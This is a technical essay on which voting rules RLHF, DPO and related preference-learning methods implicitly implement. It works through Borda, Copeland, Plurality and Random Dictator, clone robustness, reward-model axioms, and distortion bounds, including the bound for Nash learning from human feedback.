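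The reward learned by a trained model in their simulation also closely tracked the Borda score rather than average utility. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued the option at a. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued it at 2a and the other half at 0. Average utility rises steadily through 0.8, but the Borda score drops there from 0.9 to 0.45 because half the population ranks the option at the bottom.

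They also trained language-model reward models on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and labels for harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%, and one trained on the mixture did so in 25.1%. Pooling produced a compromise between the two standards, but this test can't distinguish Borda from other compromises.

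### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the same loss but replaces r(x) with λ times the logarithm of the ratio of x's new probability to its probability under the reference policy. If the policy can take any form, the loss has its minimum at the same reward differences, so the probabilities of the outputs with the highest Borda scores grow by the largest factor. Halpern and colleagues prove the same relation for a policy trained on a separate reward model with a KL penalty.

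With λ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the five annotators' comparisons produce a policy that outputs A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%. Each output's Borda score determines how much it gains, but its final probability also depends on the reference policy, so the reference policy can change how the methods compare on welfare.

### Majority labels give Copeland

Suppose developers first take a majority vote on each pair and record only the winner. Every p(x, y) is then 1 or 0, or one half for a tie. Summing these values over y gives x's Copeland score, the number of contests it wins with each tie counted as half, so the same proof shows that outputs are ordered by Copeland score. Halpern and colleagues state this result and report that many prominent deployments reduce votes to majority labels, treating the lost information as noise.

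The five annotators' majority labels put A above B and C, and B above C. Widening the gaps between the rewards then always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best fit. Adding a regulariser, a penalty on large rewards, solves this. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards, A receives 1.76, B receives 0 and C receives −1.76. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof covers such a penalty, so the order is still correct.

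This difference may explain a conflicting account of RLHF. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe reward-based RLHF and DPO as akin to computing Copeland winners. In their example, every pair is either unanimous or exactly tied. Borda and Copeland give the same order there because Copeland has no narrow wins to overvalue.

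The two rules also coincide on the recorded data if developers collect one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities under this condition. But a single label may differ from what most annotators prefer. If a randomly drawn annotator labels each of the three pairs in the example, B wins the most contests 40% of the time, A wins the most 36% of the time, and all three tie 24% of the time. Each output's expected number of wins is proportional to its Borda score in the full population. Taking the majority of one label per pair therefore changes nothing, and the data still favour B on average.

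### Favourites give Random Dictator and Plurality

Pairwise votes are enough to calculate Borda and Copeland scores, but not to count first choices. Suppose one pair of annotators ranks three outputs B, A, C and C, A, B, and another pair ranks them A, B, C and C, B, A. Within each pair of annotators, every contest between two outputs is tied 1 to 1, but the first choices are B and C in the first pair and A and C in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award fixed points for each place on a ballot, Borda is the only one that pairwise shares can determine. A pipeline that keeps only those shares therefore can't implement Plurality.

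Fine-tuning directly on each annotator's favourite output does implement Random Dictator. The usual fine-tuning loss is the average of −log π(x) over the training examples, where π(x) is the policy's probability of writing x. An unrestricted policy minimises this loss by matching the frequencies in the data. Here those are 60% for A and 40% for B, which are also the probabilities Random Dictator gives them.

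If developers instead fine-tune on the winner of every pairwise vote, the policy's probabilities become proportional to the Borda scores, which gives A 40%, B 47% and C 13%.

Always taking the most likely output of the policy trained on favourites gives Plurality, because that is the output the most annotators rank first. However, language models write one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely complete output. Suppose 40% of annotators favour an output that begins with "No", while two other outputs, both beginning with "Yes", are each the favourite of 30%. Plurality chooses the "No" output. Choosing token by token starts with "Yes", which has a combined probability of 60%, and so undoes some of the vote splitting that makes Plurality perform badly.

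Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled comparisons can implement Random Dictator. They study a model that chooses between two options at random, using the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. If people's utilities are linear in a fixed set of features and the model faces the same mix of pairs as in training, each person's expected utility is the same as if a randomly drawn annotator had decided each pair. When labels are noiseless and every pair has the same mix of annotators, that procedure is Random Dictator.

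This result follows from the same equation that gave the Borda rule. In the five-annotator example, the fitted model chooses A in 60% of A's comparisons, just as a randomly drawn annotator would, although it chooses A over B only 42% of the time. How a model uses the fitted rewards therefore matters as much as how developers fit them. A policy that maximises the fitted reward outputs the Borda winner, while a model that samples between two options matches a random dictatorship on average.

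### Whole rankings give a different rule

Splitting annotators' rankings into pairs implements the Borda rule if every ranking covers the same outputs. Developers can instead fit the Plackett-Luce model to the complete rankings. The loss for each ranking is then the negative log of its probability under the model, computed from the same strengths as the Bradley-Terry loss.

For the five annotators, this loss gives rewards of 0.80 for A, 1.29 for B and 0 for C, so B again comes first. But the loss does not always pick the Borda winner. Suppose 52 annotators rank outputs X, Y, Z and 48 rank them Z, Y, X. X beats each of the others by 52 to 48 and has the most first places, so it wins under Plurality, Copeland and Borda. The Plackett-Luce loss gives rewards of 0.14 to X, 0.41 to Y and 0 to Z, so Y comes first.

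When an annotator ranks X first, Y second and Z third, the Plackett-Luce loss gives Y's defeat by X less weight than its win over Z. It treats X's first place as one draw from three outputs, so Y and Z share the defeat. Second place is a contest between only Y and Z, so Y gets full credit for winning it. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives Y's defeat and its win equal weight.

If all annotators assigned the outputs the same underlying strengths and differed only through noise, both methods would recover those strengths with enough data. The methods differ when the underlying strengths vary between annotators, which is the case that matters for pooling. Goyal and Sarmasarkar's theorems use Plackett-Luce to generate ballots and don't cover a rule that chooses its winner by fitting the same model to a divided population.

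### Sampling and near-duplicates can change the winner

The Borda result depends on how often annotators compare each pair. Suppose developers collect fewer labels on the B–C pair than on each of the other two. The equation at the minimum weights each pair by its number of labels, so B's unanimous win over C counts for less. If the B–C pair has one third as many labels as each other pair, A and B receive equal rewards. If it has fewer than that, A ranks first, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged.

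Sampling outputs from a language model can easily produce this imbalance. If the model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, independent draws produce the pairs A–B and A–C each three times as often as B–C. A and B both have a win rate of 54% against a random draw, counting a comparison of identical outputs as half a win. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem still holds, but the Borda scores now depend on how often the model writes each output as well as on the annotators' preferences.

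Even this weighted version can fail if developers don't draw the two outputs independently. The fitted model still matches each output's average win rate over the comparisons in the data, but different outputs may have faced different opponents. An output can have a high win rate because its opponents were weak, so ranking outputs by reward may not give the same order as ranking them by win rate.

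Near-duplicate outputs have the same effect as uneven sampling. If three almost identical versions replace A and split the votes evenly among themselves, while B and C stay the same, versions of A make up 60% of the candidates and each ties with B. Adding a fourth version puts all four ahead of B. Under Plurality, duplicates hurt A instead. With three versions, each should get about 20% of the first choices, so B wins with 40%. Copeland still ranks the versions of A above B and C, and Random Dictator still chooses some version of A 60% of the time.

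Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method, even with a regulariser, is not robust to near-duplicate outputs. Under a robust method, adding a near-duplicate would barely change the rewards of the existing outputs, and the duplicate would receive nearly the same reward as the original. They propose weighting each output by the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison by the product of its two outputs' weights.

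In the example, the versions of A would share roughly one output's weight, so B returns to first place if A, B and C represent equally large regions. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust when preferences change smoothly between similar outputs. In their experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. The weighted fit is still a form of Borda, since it matches weighted average win rates.

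The remedy requires a measure of distance between outputs, and Halpern and colleagues point out that its guarantee depends on which measure is chosen. If the measure treats a polite refusal and a blunt refusal as near-duplicates, they get less combined weight than if it separates them. This distance describes how similar two outputs are, which doesn't imply the metric theorems' assumption that an annotator's cost for an output is a distance.

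### Reward models that can't score every output freely

A real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text instead of storing a separate number for each output, so changing one output's reward changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, called linear social choice, in which the reward and each annotator's utility are each a weighted sum of fixed features.

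Ge and colleagues test two requirements. Pareto optimality means that if every annotator prefers one output to another, the preferred output receives the higher reward. Majority consistency means that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking that the model can represent, the rewards reproduce that ranking. Borda satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency, as the five-annotator example shows. They prove that the linear Bradley-Terry fit can fail both.

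In their example of the Pareto failure, each output has two features. Two thirds of annotators value the sum of the features, while the other third want the first feature as low as possible and don't care about the second. Three outputs have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse. The best linear fit is 0.47 times the first feature, with no weight on the second.

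We now add a near-copy of each output, where the copy of the third has the values (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers this copy to the original because its features sum to 0.01 instead of 0, and the smaller group prefers it because its first feature is lower. The copies barely alter the fit, so the reward model ranks this copy slightly below the original even though everyone prefers it. The larger differences between the other outputs determine the weights, and the difference between this copy and the original is too small to affect them much.

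Majority labels fix only one of the two failures. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted to majority labels satisfies majority consistency for almost any loss function, but that every linear rule that uses only these labels can violate Pareto optimality. A unanimous preference and a bare majority produce the same label, so the rule may violate the unanimous preference when no linear reward fits all the labels.

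Both requirements can still fail with a more flexible reward function. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, even with only three annotators. The construction uses more outputs as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The paper also proves Pareto failures for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters.

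The same paper proves that a suitable dataset can restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards. If the feature differences between compared outputs all have the same length and cover all directions uniformly, then under some further assumptions the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including on outputs that annotators never compared. Majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons are unlikely to be this uniform, and the paper presents its theorem as a reason to study how developers select and reweight data. Dong and colleagues credit the paper with a reweighting that guarantees both Pareto optimality and majority consistency, which is more than its latest version proves.

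*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for fitting linear rewards that produces fewer violations of each requirement than the linear Bradley-Terry fit, on both synthetic and real data. The algorithm also works with incomplete rankings and with majority cycles, in which each output loses to another.

Features also determine which outputs count as separate candidates. If B and C have the same features in the five-annotator example, the reward model must give them the same reward. A beats each of them with 60% of the vote, so A's reward is 0.41 higher than theirs. Dong and colleagues show that adding detail to the features reduces this kind of error but can reveal majority cycles that no single score can fit. In experiments on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

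### Losses designed to imitate other rules

Developers who want a different voting rule could change the loss instead of the labels. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses intended to reproduce Copeland and Kemeny. Kemeny chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. The paper's Soft Kemeny loss is a smooth curve that approaches 1 when the reward model disagrees with an annotator's vote on a pair and 0 when it agrees. As the curve becomes steeper, the total loss approaches the number of disagreements, which is what Kemeny minimises.

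The Soft Copeland loss falls as the reward gap in favour of a vote's preferred response grows, but it levels off, so a very large gap lowers the loss little more than a moderate one. A small penalty on large gaps keeps the rewards finite. An and colleagues prove that, for any single pair, minimising this loss gives the majority's choice the higher reward.

The first experiment compared the Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny losses with the Bradley-Terry loss on artificial preferences over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. The preferences included clear rankings, near-ties and majority cycles. Bradley-Terry failed to recover the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tied cases. Soft Copeland recovered it when the majorities were stable but was unreliable near ties. Soft Kemeny came much closer than Bradley-Terry to the Kemeny ranking. In a second experiment,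 which mixed groups with different preferences, Bradley-Terry often failed to choose the alternative that beat all the others, while Soft Kemeny always chose it.

The proof about single pairs doesn't establish that Soft Copeland gives the Copeland winner overall. Averaged over annotators, the credit for ordering a pair correctly is proportional to the majority's margin on that pair. If every pair has the same number of votes and the credit becomes all-or-nothing, the loss favors the ranking that agrees with the most votes, which is the Kemeny ranking. An and colleagues prove that a Copeland count emerges in this limit, but that count uses wins under the learned rewards rather than the annotators' votes.

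Copeland and Kemeny choose the same winner whenever one output beats all the others, so they can differ only when no output does. Suppose A beats B, C and D by 52 to 48 and loses to E by 90 to 10. B, C and D each beat E by 52 to 48 and beat one another in a cycle by the same margin. Copeland chooses A, which wins three contests, while no other output wins more than two. Kemeny always places E above A, because reversing that result would lose 80 net votes, more than reversing all nine other results combined. Soft Copeland also places E above A in its sharp limit. Training on majority labels with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and a regulariser would put A first.

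## The case that the ranking carries over: rules that read whole rankings do better

The metric theorems assume that preferences come from distances, which nothing in an RLHF pipeline guarantees. The best argument for applying them anyway is that a similar split between rules appears without distances. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal keep the Plackett-Luce noise and the very large electorate but let each voter assign any utility between 0 and 1 to each candidate. The distortion of Copeland and Borda, which use every comparison on a ballot, then stays bounded however many candidates there are. Plurality and Random Dictator, which use only first choices, do much worse when there are many candidates.

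### How mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

Strength here is e^(β × utility), where β is the noise parameter. Gölz and colleagues suggest choosing a realistic β based on how often a person would pick the worst possible output over the best. If that happens 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6. The numerical examples below use this value unless otherwise stated.

Noise helps here, as in the metric model, because weak preferences partly cancel out. The vote totals then reflect how strongly voters feel, which a single ballot can't show. In the earlier tied election, fifty voters value a at 0.01 and b at slightly less, while the other fifty value b at 1 and a at 0. With noise, the first fifty split almost evenly and nearly all of the second fifty vote for b, which wins with about 74 votes.

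Gölz and colleagues took this idea from a simpler model by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each voter names one candidate with probability equal to the voter's utility for it. A candidate's expected number of votes then equals its total utility, so the best candidate wins a large election. Bradley-Terry votes lack this property because the probability of a vote does not rise linearly with utility. A voter who prefers W to X by 0.01 votes for W about 51.15% of the time, 1.15 percentage points above an even split. A voter who prefers X by 1 votes for X 99% of the time, so a preference a hundred times as strong adds only 49 points.

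Weak preferences therefore still count for too much, but by a limited factor. A unit of utility moves at most 1.15 votes when the gaps are tiny and at least 0.49 votes when they are as large as possible, and 1.15/0.49 is about 2.34. Suppose 10% of voters value X at 1 and W at 0, while the other 90% value W at 0.048 and X at 0. W narrowly wins a majority vote, although X's average utility is 2.3 times as high. No two-candidate majority vote can do worse than 2.34, and the general formula for this limit is

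c = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

More data of the same kind can't remove the remaining loss. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) therefore uses annotators' response times to look for the missing information, with a psychological model in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Without recorded times, that model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

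Asking the same person repeatedly would also work, because the gap between two utilities can be inferred from how often the person makes mistakes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that in a January 2024 dataset of comparisons between language models, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. With so few votes per person, developers have to rely on the pooled totals.

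### Why Copeland and Borda share a ceiling

Alipour and Goyal prove that both rules have distortion at most 2c, which equals β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). At β = 4.6 the bound is 4.69, so the winner always has at least 21% of the best candidate's average utility.

The proof for Copeland starts as in the metric setting. Let W be the winner and B the best candidate, with average utilities w and b. Either W beats B directly, and the ratio b/w is at most 2.34, or W beats some candidate Y that beats B. In the second case, applying the two-candidate limit twice gives a bound of 2.34², or about 5.5. Alipour and Goyal get a smaller bound by comparing W and B with the same opponent.

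Let z be the vote share that a candidate valued at 0 by every voter would get against Y. W's share against Y is at most z + 1.15w, because a unit of utility never adds more than 1.15 votes. B's share against Y is at least z + 0.49(b − y), where y is Y's average utility. Since W gets at least half the vote against Y and B gets at most half, 1.15w ≥ 0.49(b − y), so b − y ≤ 2.34w. The two-candidate limit applied to W and Y gives y ≤ 2.34w. Adding these gives b ≤ 4.69w.

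The proof for Borda uses the same arithmetic, with the average of all the other candidates in place of Y. If W beats B directly, the ratio is again at most 2.34. If it doesn't, W must make up the difference against the other candidates, because its Borda score is at least as high as B's, so B's average utility exceeds the mean of the others' by at most 2.34w. W's score is also at least the average score, so the mean of the others' utilities is at most 2.34w. Adding the two bounds shows that B's average utility is again at most 4.69w.

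Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved a ceiling of c² for Borda, and the two-step argument gives the same ceiling for Copeland. Alipour and Goyal's ceiling is lower only when c is above 2, which means β above about 3.8. For noisier votes, c² is lower. At β = 1, for example, it is 1.17, while Alipour and Goyal's ceiling is 2.16.

Neither rule does much better than the ceiling when β is large, since there are populations in which each has a distortion close to β. Alipour and Goyal's example for Copeland uses three candidates and three groups of voters. A version of it for β = 4.6 looks like this:

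| Share of voters | Utility of B | Utility of Y | Utility of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 83% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

W beats Y with 50.2% of the vote, Y beats B with 50.2%, and B beats W with 53.1%. Each candidate wins one contest, and Copeland ignores margins, so it elects W if its tie-breaking order favours W, although B's average utility is 2.9 times as high as W's. Borda elects B because it counts B's larger margin over W. But Borda scores also depend on which other candidates are present. If twenty identical candidates replace Y, the contests against them dominate the scores, and Borda elects W too.

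### How rules based on first choices fail

Plurality fails through vote splitting, as it does in the metric model. In Alipour and Goyal's example, a minority values W at 1 and every other candidate at 0. The majority values W at 0 and each of the other m − 1 candidates at 1, so majority voters' first choices are spread evenly among those candidates. With 12 candidates at β = 4.6, W wins if just over 9.2% of voters support it, even though every other candidate has about 9.9 times W's average utility. With 100 candidates, the ratio is about 50.

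Alipour and Goyal simplify this calculation to a bound of roughly min(e^β, m)/2 − 1, which holds for at least four candidates and β of at least ln 4 (about 1.39). The e^β appears because W's supporters also make mistakes. When there are thousands of other candidates, each has only a small chance of taking first place on a supporter's ballot, but together they take first place on most of those ballots. The ratio in this example therefore levels off at e^β, or 99, as m grows. They also prove an upper bound of e^(2β)/β for Plurality, about 2,130 at this noise level. Plurality's distortion is therefore high but finite, whereas in the metric model it grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

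Random Dictator has no such limit. In a simple example, 1% of voters value B at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 99% value everything at 0. The indifferent voters rank at random, so with five candidates B gets about 21% of the first places, and Random Dictator delivers about 21% of the available welfare on average, a ratio of 4.8. As the group that cares shrinks, the ratio approaches m, whatever the value of β. In a large enough election, Copeland and Borda both choose B, because the indifferent voters' rankings cancel out and the 1% decide every pairwise contest involving B. The margin is small, with B expected to get 50.5% of the vote in each contest.

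Alipour and Goyal prove the linear growth using a different population, split into m − 1 groups. Each group has its own favourite, worth 1 to its members and nothing to anyone else, and everyone values B at slightly less than 1. As β goes to infinity, every voter picks their group's favourite and B is never chosen. The proof needs that limit. At β = 4.6 with five candidates, voters often pick B by mistake, and the ratio is at most about 2.1. The example with indifferent voters shows that the linear growth does not depend on nearly noiseless votes.

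Information about last places does not solve the problem. Alipour and Goyal show that Plurality Veto, the rule with the best deterministic guarantee in the noiseless metric model, has a distortion of at least β ln(m)/6 under certain conditions on β and m. With 400 candidates, their proof covers β from about 7.8 to 22. This lower bound exceeds the upper bound for Copeland and Borda only with more than about 400 candidates, so it is weak evidence about shorter lists.

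### How many outputs it takes to separate the rules

The rules provably differ once the lower bound for a first-choice rule exceeds the ceiling for Copeland and Borda, which is the smaller of 2c and c². The table shows the smallest number of outputs at which this happens for three noise levels. For Plurality, the first figure uses Alipour and Goyal's stated bound, and the second uses an exact calculation for the same population.

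| How often the worst output beats the best | β | Ceiling for Copeland and Borda | Random Dictator | Plurality, stated bound | Plurality, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 2.68 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4.69 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 6.92 | 7 | 16 | 8 |

These numbers are small compared with the dozens of candidates that the metric proof needs at θ = 4. The order of the rules is unsettled for fewer outputs than these. With two outputs, Copeland, Borda and Plurality are all majority rule, with a distortion of 2.34. With three or four, the published upper bound on Plurality's distortion is in the hundreds at β = 1.0 × ln 99, which is far too loose to show whether Plurality is better or worse than Copeland.

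### Which comparisons survive

For each pair of rules, the table shows which has lower distortion under each of the two models when there are many candidates and the noise level is fixed.

| Pair | Metric model | Utility model |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland and Plurality | Copeland | Copeland |
| Copeland and Random Dictator | Copeland | Copeland |
| Borda and Plurality | Borda | Borda |
| Borda and Random Dictator | Borda if θ is below 3, Random Dictator if above | Borda |
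| Copeland and Borda | Copeland if θ is above 2, otherwise unknown | Same ceiling |
| Random Dictator and Plurality | Random Dictator | Plurality |

The split between whole-ranking rules and first-choice rules carries over from distances to utilities, but the order within each group does not. The split is clearer with utilities, because with distances Borda does worse than Random Dictator if votes are accurate enough. Random Dictator and Plurality swap places because only Plurality's distortion stops growing with utilities. This swap matters in practice because fine-tuning a model on annotators' favourite outputs implements Random Dictator. The metric theorems make that look much safer than always choosing the most popular favourite, but under the utility theorems it eventually does worse.

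The loss of Copeland's lead over Borda is the change that affects the most pipelines. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda score, while one fitted to majority labels ranks them by Copeland score. The metric theorems therefore imply that developers with many outputs and fairly accurate annotators should take majority votes before training. In the utility model, doing so doesn't improve the guarantee and discards margins that sometimes identify the better output. Alipour and Goyal present their bound as theoretical support for the Borda-style methods already in use.

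Their bound for Borda also holds when developers draw some outputs more often than others, as can happen in real data, provided they draw the two outputs in each pair independently. The Borda scores then give more weight to comparisons with the more common outputs. The proof applies to each opponent separately, so this weighting doesn't change the bound. It may change the winner, but the winner's average utility still can't fall below 21% of the best output's.

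The guarantee depends on those independent draws, which not every comparison system uses. Gölz and colleagues apply the theory to public leaderboards that rank language models by a Bradley-Terry fit to users' votes. The top model may be considerably less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, and they find that the gap could be unlimited for some correlated ways of choosing pairs. This concerns them because Chatbot Arena, one such leaderboard, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

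For developers who don't know which model of preferences is right, Copeland is the safer choice of the two. Its distortion is at most 2 in the metric model at θ = 2 and at most 4.69 in the utility model at β = 4.6. Alipour and Goyal describe it as close to the "best of both distortion worlds" among deterministic rules. They also prove that, when β is large, no deterministic rule based on majority results, or on margins rounded to a fixed precision, has distortion below about 5β/8. Copeland's distortion is close to β in that case, so a better rule of this kind could reduce the worst case by at most about three eighths. Maximal Lotteries, a randomised rule, has distortion of about β/2.

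### The same votes can support two measures of welfare

The two noise models can assign the same probability to every ranking. The metric model gives a candidate at distance d a strength of d^−θ, which equals e^(−θ ln d). It is therefore a Plackett-Luce model in which a voter's utility for a candidate is minus the logarithm of its distance, with θ in place of β.

Utilities between 0 and 1 require a limit on how much the distances vary. If the farthest candidate is R times as far from a voter as the nearest, the logarithms of the distances span ln R, and rescaling that range to 1 gives β = θ ln R. With θ = 2, a β of 4.6 corresponds to an R of about 10. If a voter can be arbitrarily close to a candidate, as in many of the metric examples, no finite β is large enough.

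The disagreement is over whether to average distances or their logarithms. Suppose output P is at position 0 on a line and output Q is at position 5, with half of the annotators at 1 and half at 9. All annotators are at distance 4 from Q, while half are at distance 1 from P and half are at distance 9. The average distance is 5 for P and 4 for Q, so Q is better if welfare is measured by distance. The average natural logarithm of distance is 1.10 for P and 1.39 for Q, so P is better if utility is minus the logarithm of distance.

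At θ = 2, annotators at distance 1 from P choose it 94% of the time, those at distance 9 choose it 16% of the time, and P wins with 55% of the vote. P is the better output on the utility reading, but on the metric reading its average distance from annotators is 25% greater than the other output's. Collecting more rankings would not show which reading is right, because the rankings would be the same under both. Choosing between them requires judging whether moving one annotator from distance 4 to distance 1 is worth more than moving another from 9 to 4.

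A third possibility is to keep distance as the measure of welfare and set strength to e^−d. The first half of the annotators then choose P 95% of the time and the second half less than 1% of the time, so Q wins with 52%, in agreement with the average distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar rejected this form because it depends on units, but that is less of a problem for utilities, since β fixes the unit. Using this form still means assuming that two annotators with the same β mean the same thing by one point of utility. If one of them is only more careful, the model treats that person's preferences as stronger and gives them more weight.

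### Worst cases and averages

A critic who accepts every theorem can still object that both models judge a rule by its worst case and measure welfare by an average ratio. Alipour and Goyal concede part of this, calling the criterion "unstable" because people in their model vote according to differences in utility, while distortion measures a ratio of utilities. If everyone values one output at 0.05 and another at 0.001, the first is fifty times as good by the ratio but gets only 56% of the votes.

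The ratio also depends on where zero is, which can't be inferred from the votes. In the three-group example above, suppose we halve every utility, add 0.5 and double β. Each voter's ranking probabilities stay the same, and Copeland still elects W. But B's average utility is now 0.565 and W's is 0.5225, so the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.08. Whether electing W is a serious mistake depends on whether an output that a voter ranks last is worthless or only somewhat worse than the others. The metric model avoids the mismatch because both its votes and its distortion use ratios of distances, but this assumes that a distance of zero has a real meaning.

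Alipour and Goyal say the framework needs refinement and list this among their open questions. They write that an ideal version would give practical advice to people in political science or AI alignment, fields with their own criteria for judging voting rules. They defend the present version by noting that its results agree with older arguments for the same rules. For example, Copeland, unlike Plurality, always elects a candidate that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one. This agreement is some reassurance that the split between the two groups of rules does not come only from contrived populations. But the older arguments concern elections, and they disagree about Copeland and Borda, as the distortion bounds do.

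Gölz and colleagues defend average utility as a minimum standard, calling a high average "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a population whose preferences differ. A method that can produce a very low average is a poor choice on most other grounds too, though a high average can still leave some users neglected. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to each group within it, and asks whether a model that can see a user's settings and history could meet the guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

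## The case that it does not carry over: constrained training and Nash learning

The ceilings for Borda and Copeland apply to the winning output. Preference training may not be able to make that output likely, because the KL constraint limits how much training can raise the probability of an output that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues therefore define distortion separately for training, as the highest average utility of any policy within the KL limit divided by the average utility of the policy that a method produces. An election is the special case in which the limit permits every policy.

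The order of the voting rules does not hold after this change. RLHF can do much worse than Borda does in an election, and training on majority labels can fail too. The method with the best guarantee is not one of the four rules.

### Maximal Lotteries and Nash learning

That method comes from a fifth voting rule, Maximal Lotteries, which chooses a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. This distribution is the solution to a game in which two players each name a candidate, possibly at random, and each player's score is the margin by which their candidate beats the other's. A candidate that beats all the others gets probability 1, so the rule chooses A from the five annotators' ballots in the earlier example.

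The Nash solution is a lottery only when no candidate beats all the others. In the three-group example from the previous section, W narrowly beats Y, Y narrowly beats B, and B beats W by a wider margin. Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 87% for Y, 7% for B and 6% for W. The lottery's average utility is 0.099, and the best candidate, B, has 1.3 times that utility. When Copeland's tie-break elects W, B has 2.9 times the winner's utility.

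Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues, is the same game with both players restricted to policies within the KL limit. Developers approximate the solution with online learning or self-play, in which the model's outputs compete against each other. NLHF needs an estimate of the win rate for every pair of outputs, rather than a single score for each output.

### One inequality and the bound for NLHF

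Gölz and colleagues derive their guarantees from a lemma that replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with straight lines. Let U(x) be the average utility of output x, and let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. Then

p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × U(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × U(y).

At β = 4.6, the right-hand side is 1.15 × U(x) − 0.49 × U(y). The coefficients 1.15 and 0.49 are the slopes given earlier, the most and the fewest votes that a one-unit change in utility can move.

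To prove the lemma, let d be one annotator's utility for x minus their utility for y. If d is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the chance of choosing x is at most 1.15d above one half. If d is negative, the curve lies below the line joining its values at −1 and 0, so the chance is at least 0.49 × |d| below one half. Utilities are never negative, so in both cases the chance minus one half is at most 1.15 times the utility of x minus 0.49 times the utility of y. Averaging over annotators gives the lemma.

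Both players in the game have the same options, so the optimal policy never loses on average. The NLHF policy therefore gets at least half the votes against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Applying the lemma to that contest gives 0 ≤ 1.15 × U(NLHF) − 0.49 × U(best), so the best permitted policy has at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times the average utility of the NLHF policy. In general, the bound is (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), the same as for a majority vote between two candidates.

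The argument does not depend on the reference policy, the size of the KL limit or how often annotators compare each pair. It requires only that every mixture of permitted policies is also permitted, so, as Gölz and colleagues point out, it also covers other ways of keeping the policy near the reference. If developers use a KL penalty instead of a limit, the bound holds relative to every policy no farther from the reference than the trained one.

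The proof assumes that developers know the true win rate for every pair. If there are 100 equally likely outputs and developers draw pairs independently, a given pair comes up about once in 5,000 comparisons. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out errors a model makes when extending preferences from one prompt to another.

### Why no method can do better with one comparison per person

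Suppose 2.3% of annotators value output a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value a at 0 and every other output at 0.01. Annotators in the small group choose a 99% of the time, while those in the large group choose the other output only 51.1% of the time. If the group sizes are set precisely, a wins exactly half of its comparisons. Any two other outputs also tie, because every annotator values them equally.

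Output a has 2.34 times the average utility of any other output, but every comparison is equally likely to go either way. Swapping a with another output would not change the distribution of the data, so a method that uses one comparison per person can only guess which output is best. A random guess has a ratio of 2.07 with ten outputs and 2.31 with a hundred. As the number of outputs grows and the large group's utility shrinks towards zero, the ratio tends to exactly the bound for NLHF, so no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio.

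Gölz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result that the best policy can't be determined when the form of the noise is unknown. In their example, knowing both the noise model and β exactly doesn't help, because annotators differ and the data don't show who they are.

Collecting several comparisons from each person could help. If people's errors are independent, *a* wins both of two comparisons made by the same person 25.6% of the time, compared with 25.0% for any other output. A method that looked for such patterns could identify *a*. But the lower bound still holds for any rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m to a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, since a tiny change in the utilities makes *a* lose every contest. Borda, Copeland and Maximal Lotteries all meet this condition, which most people would want of a voting rule.

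Maximal Lotteries therefore has the best possible distortion guarantee among these rules, and Borda's is strictly worse. When β = 4.6, Borda's distortion is at least 3.15 by Gölz and colleagues' lower bound and at most 4.69 by the upper bound from the previous section.

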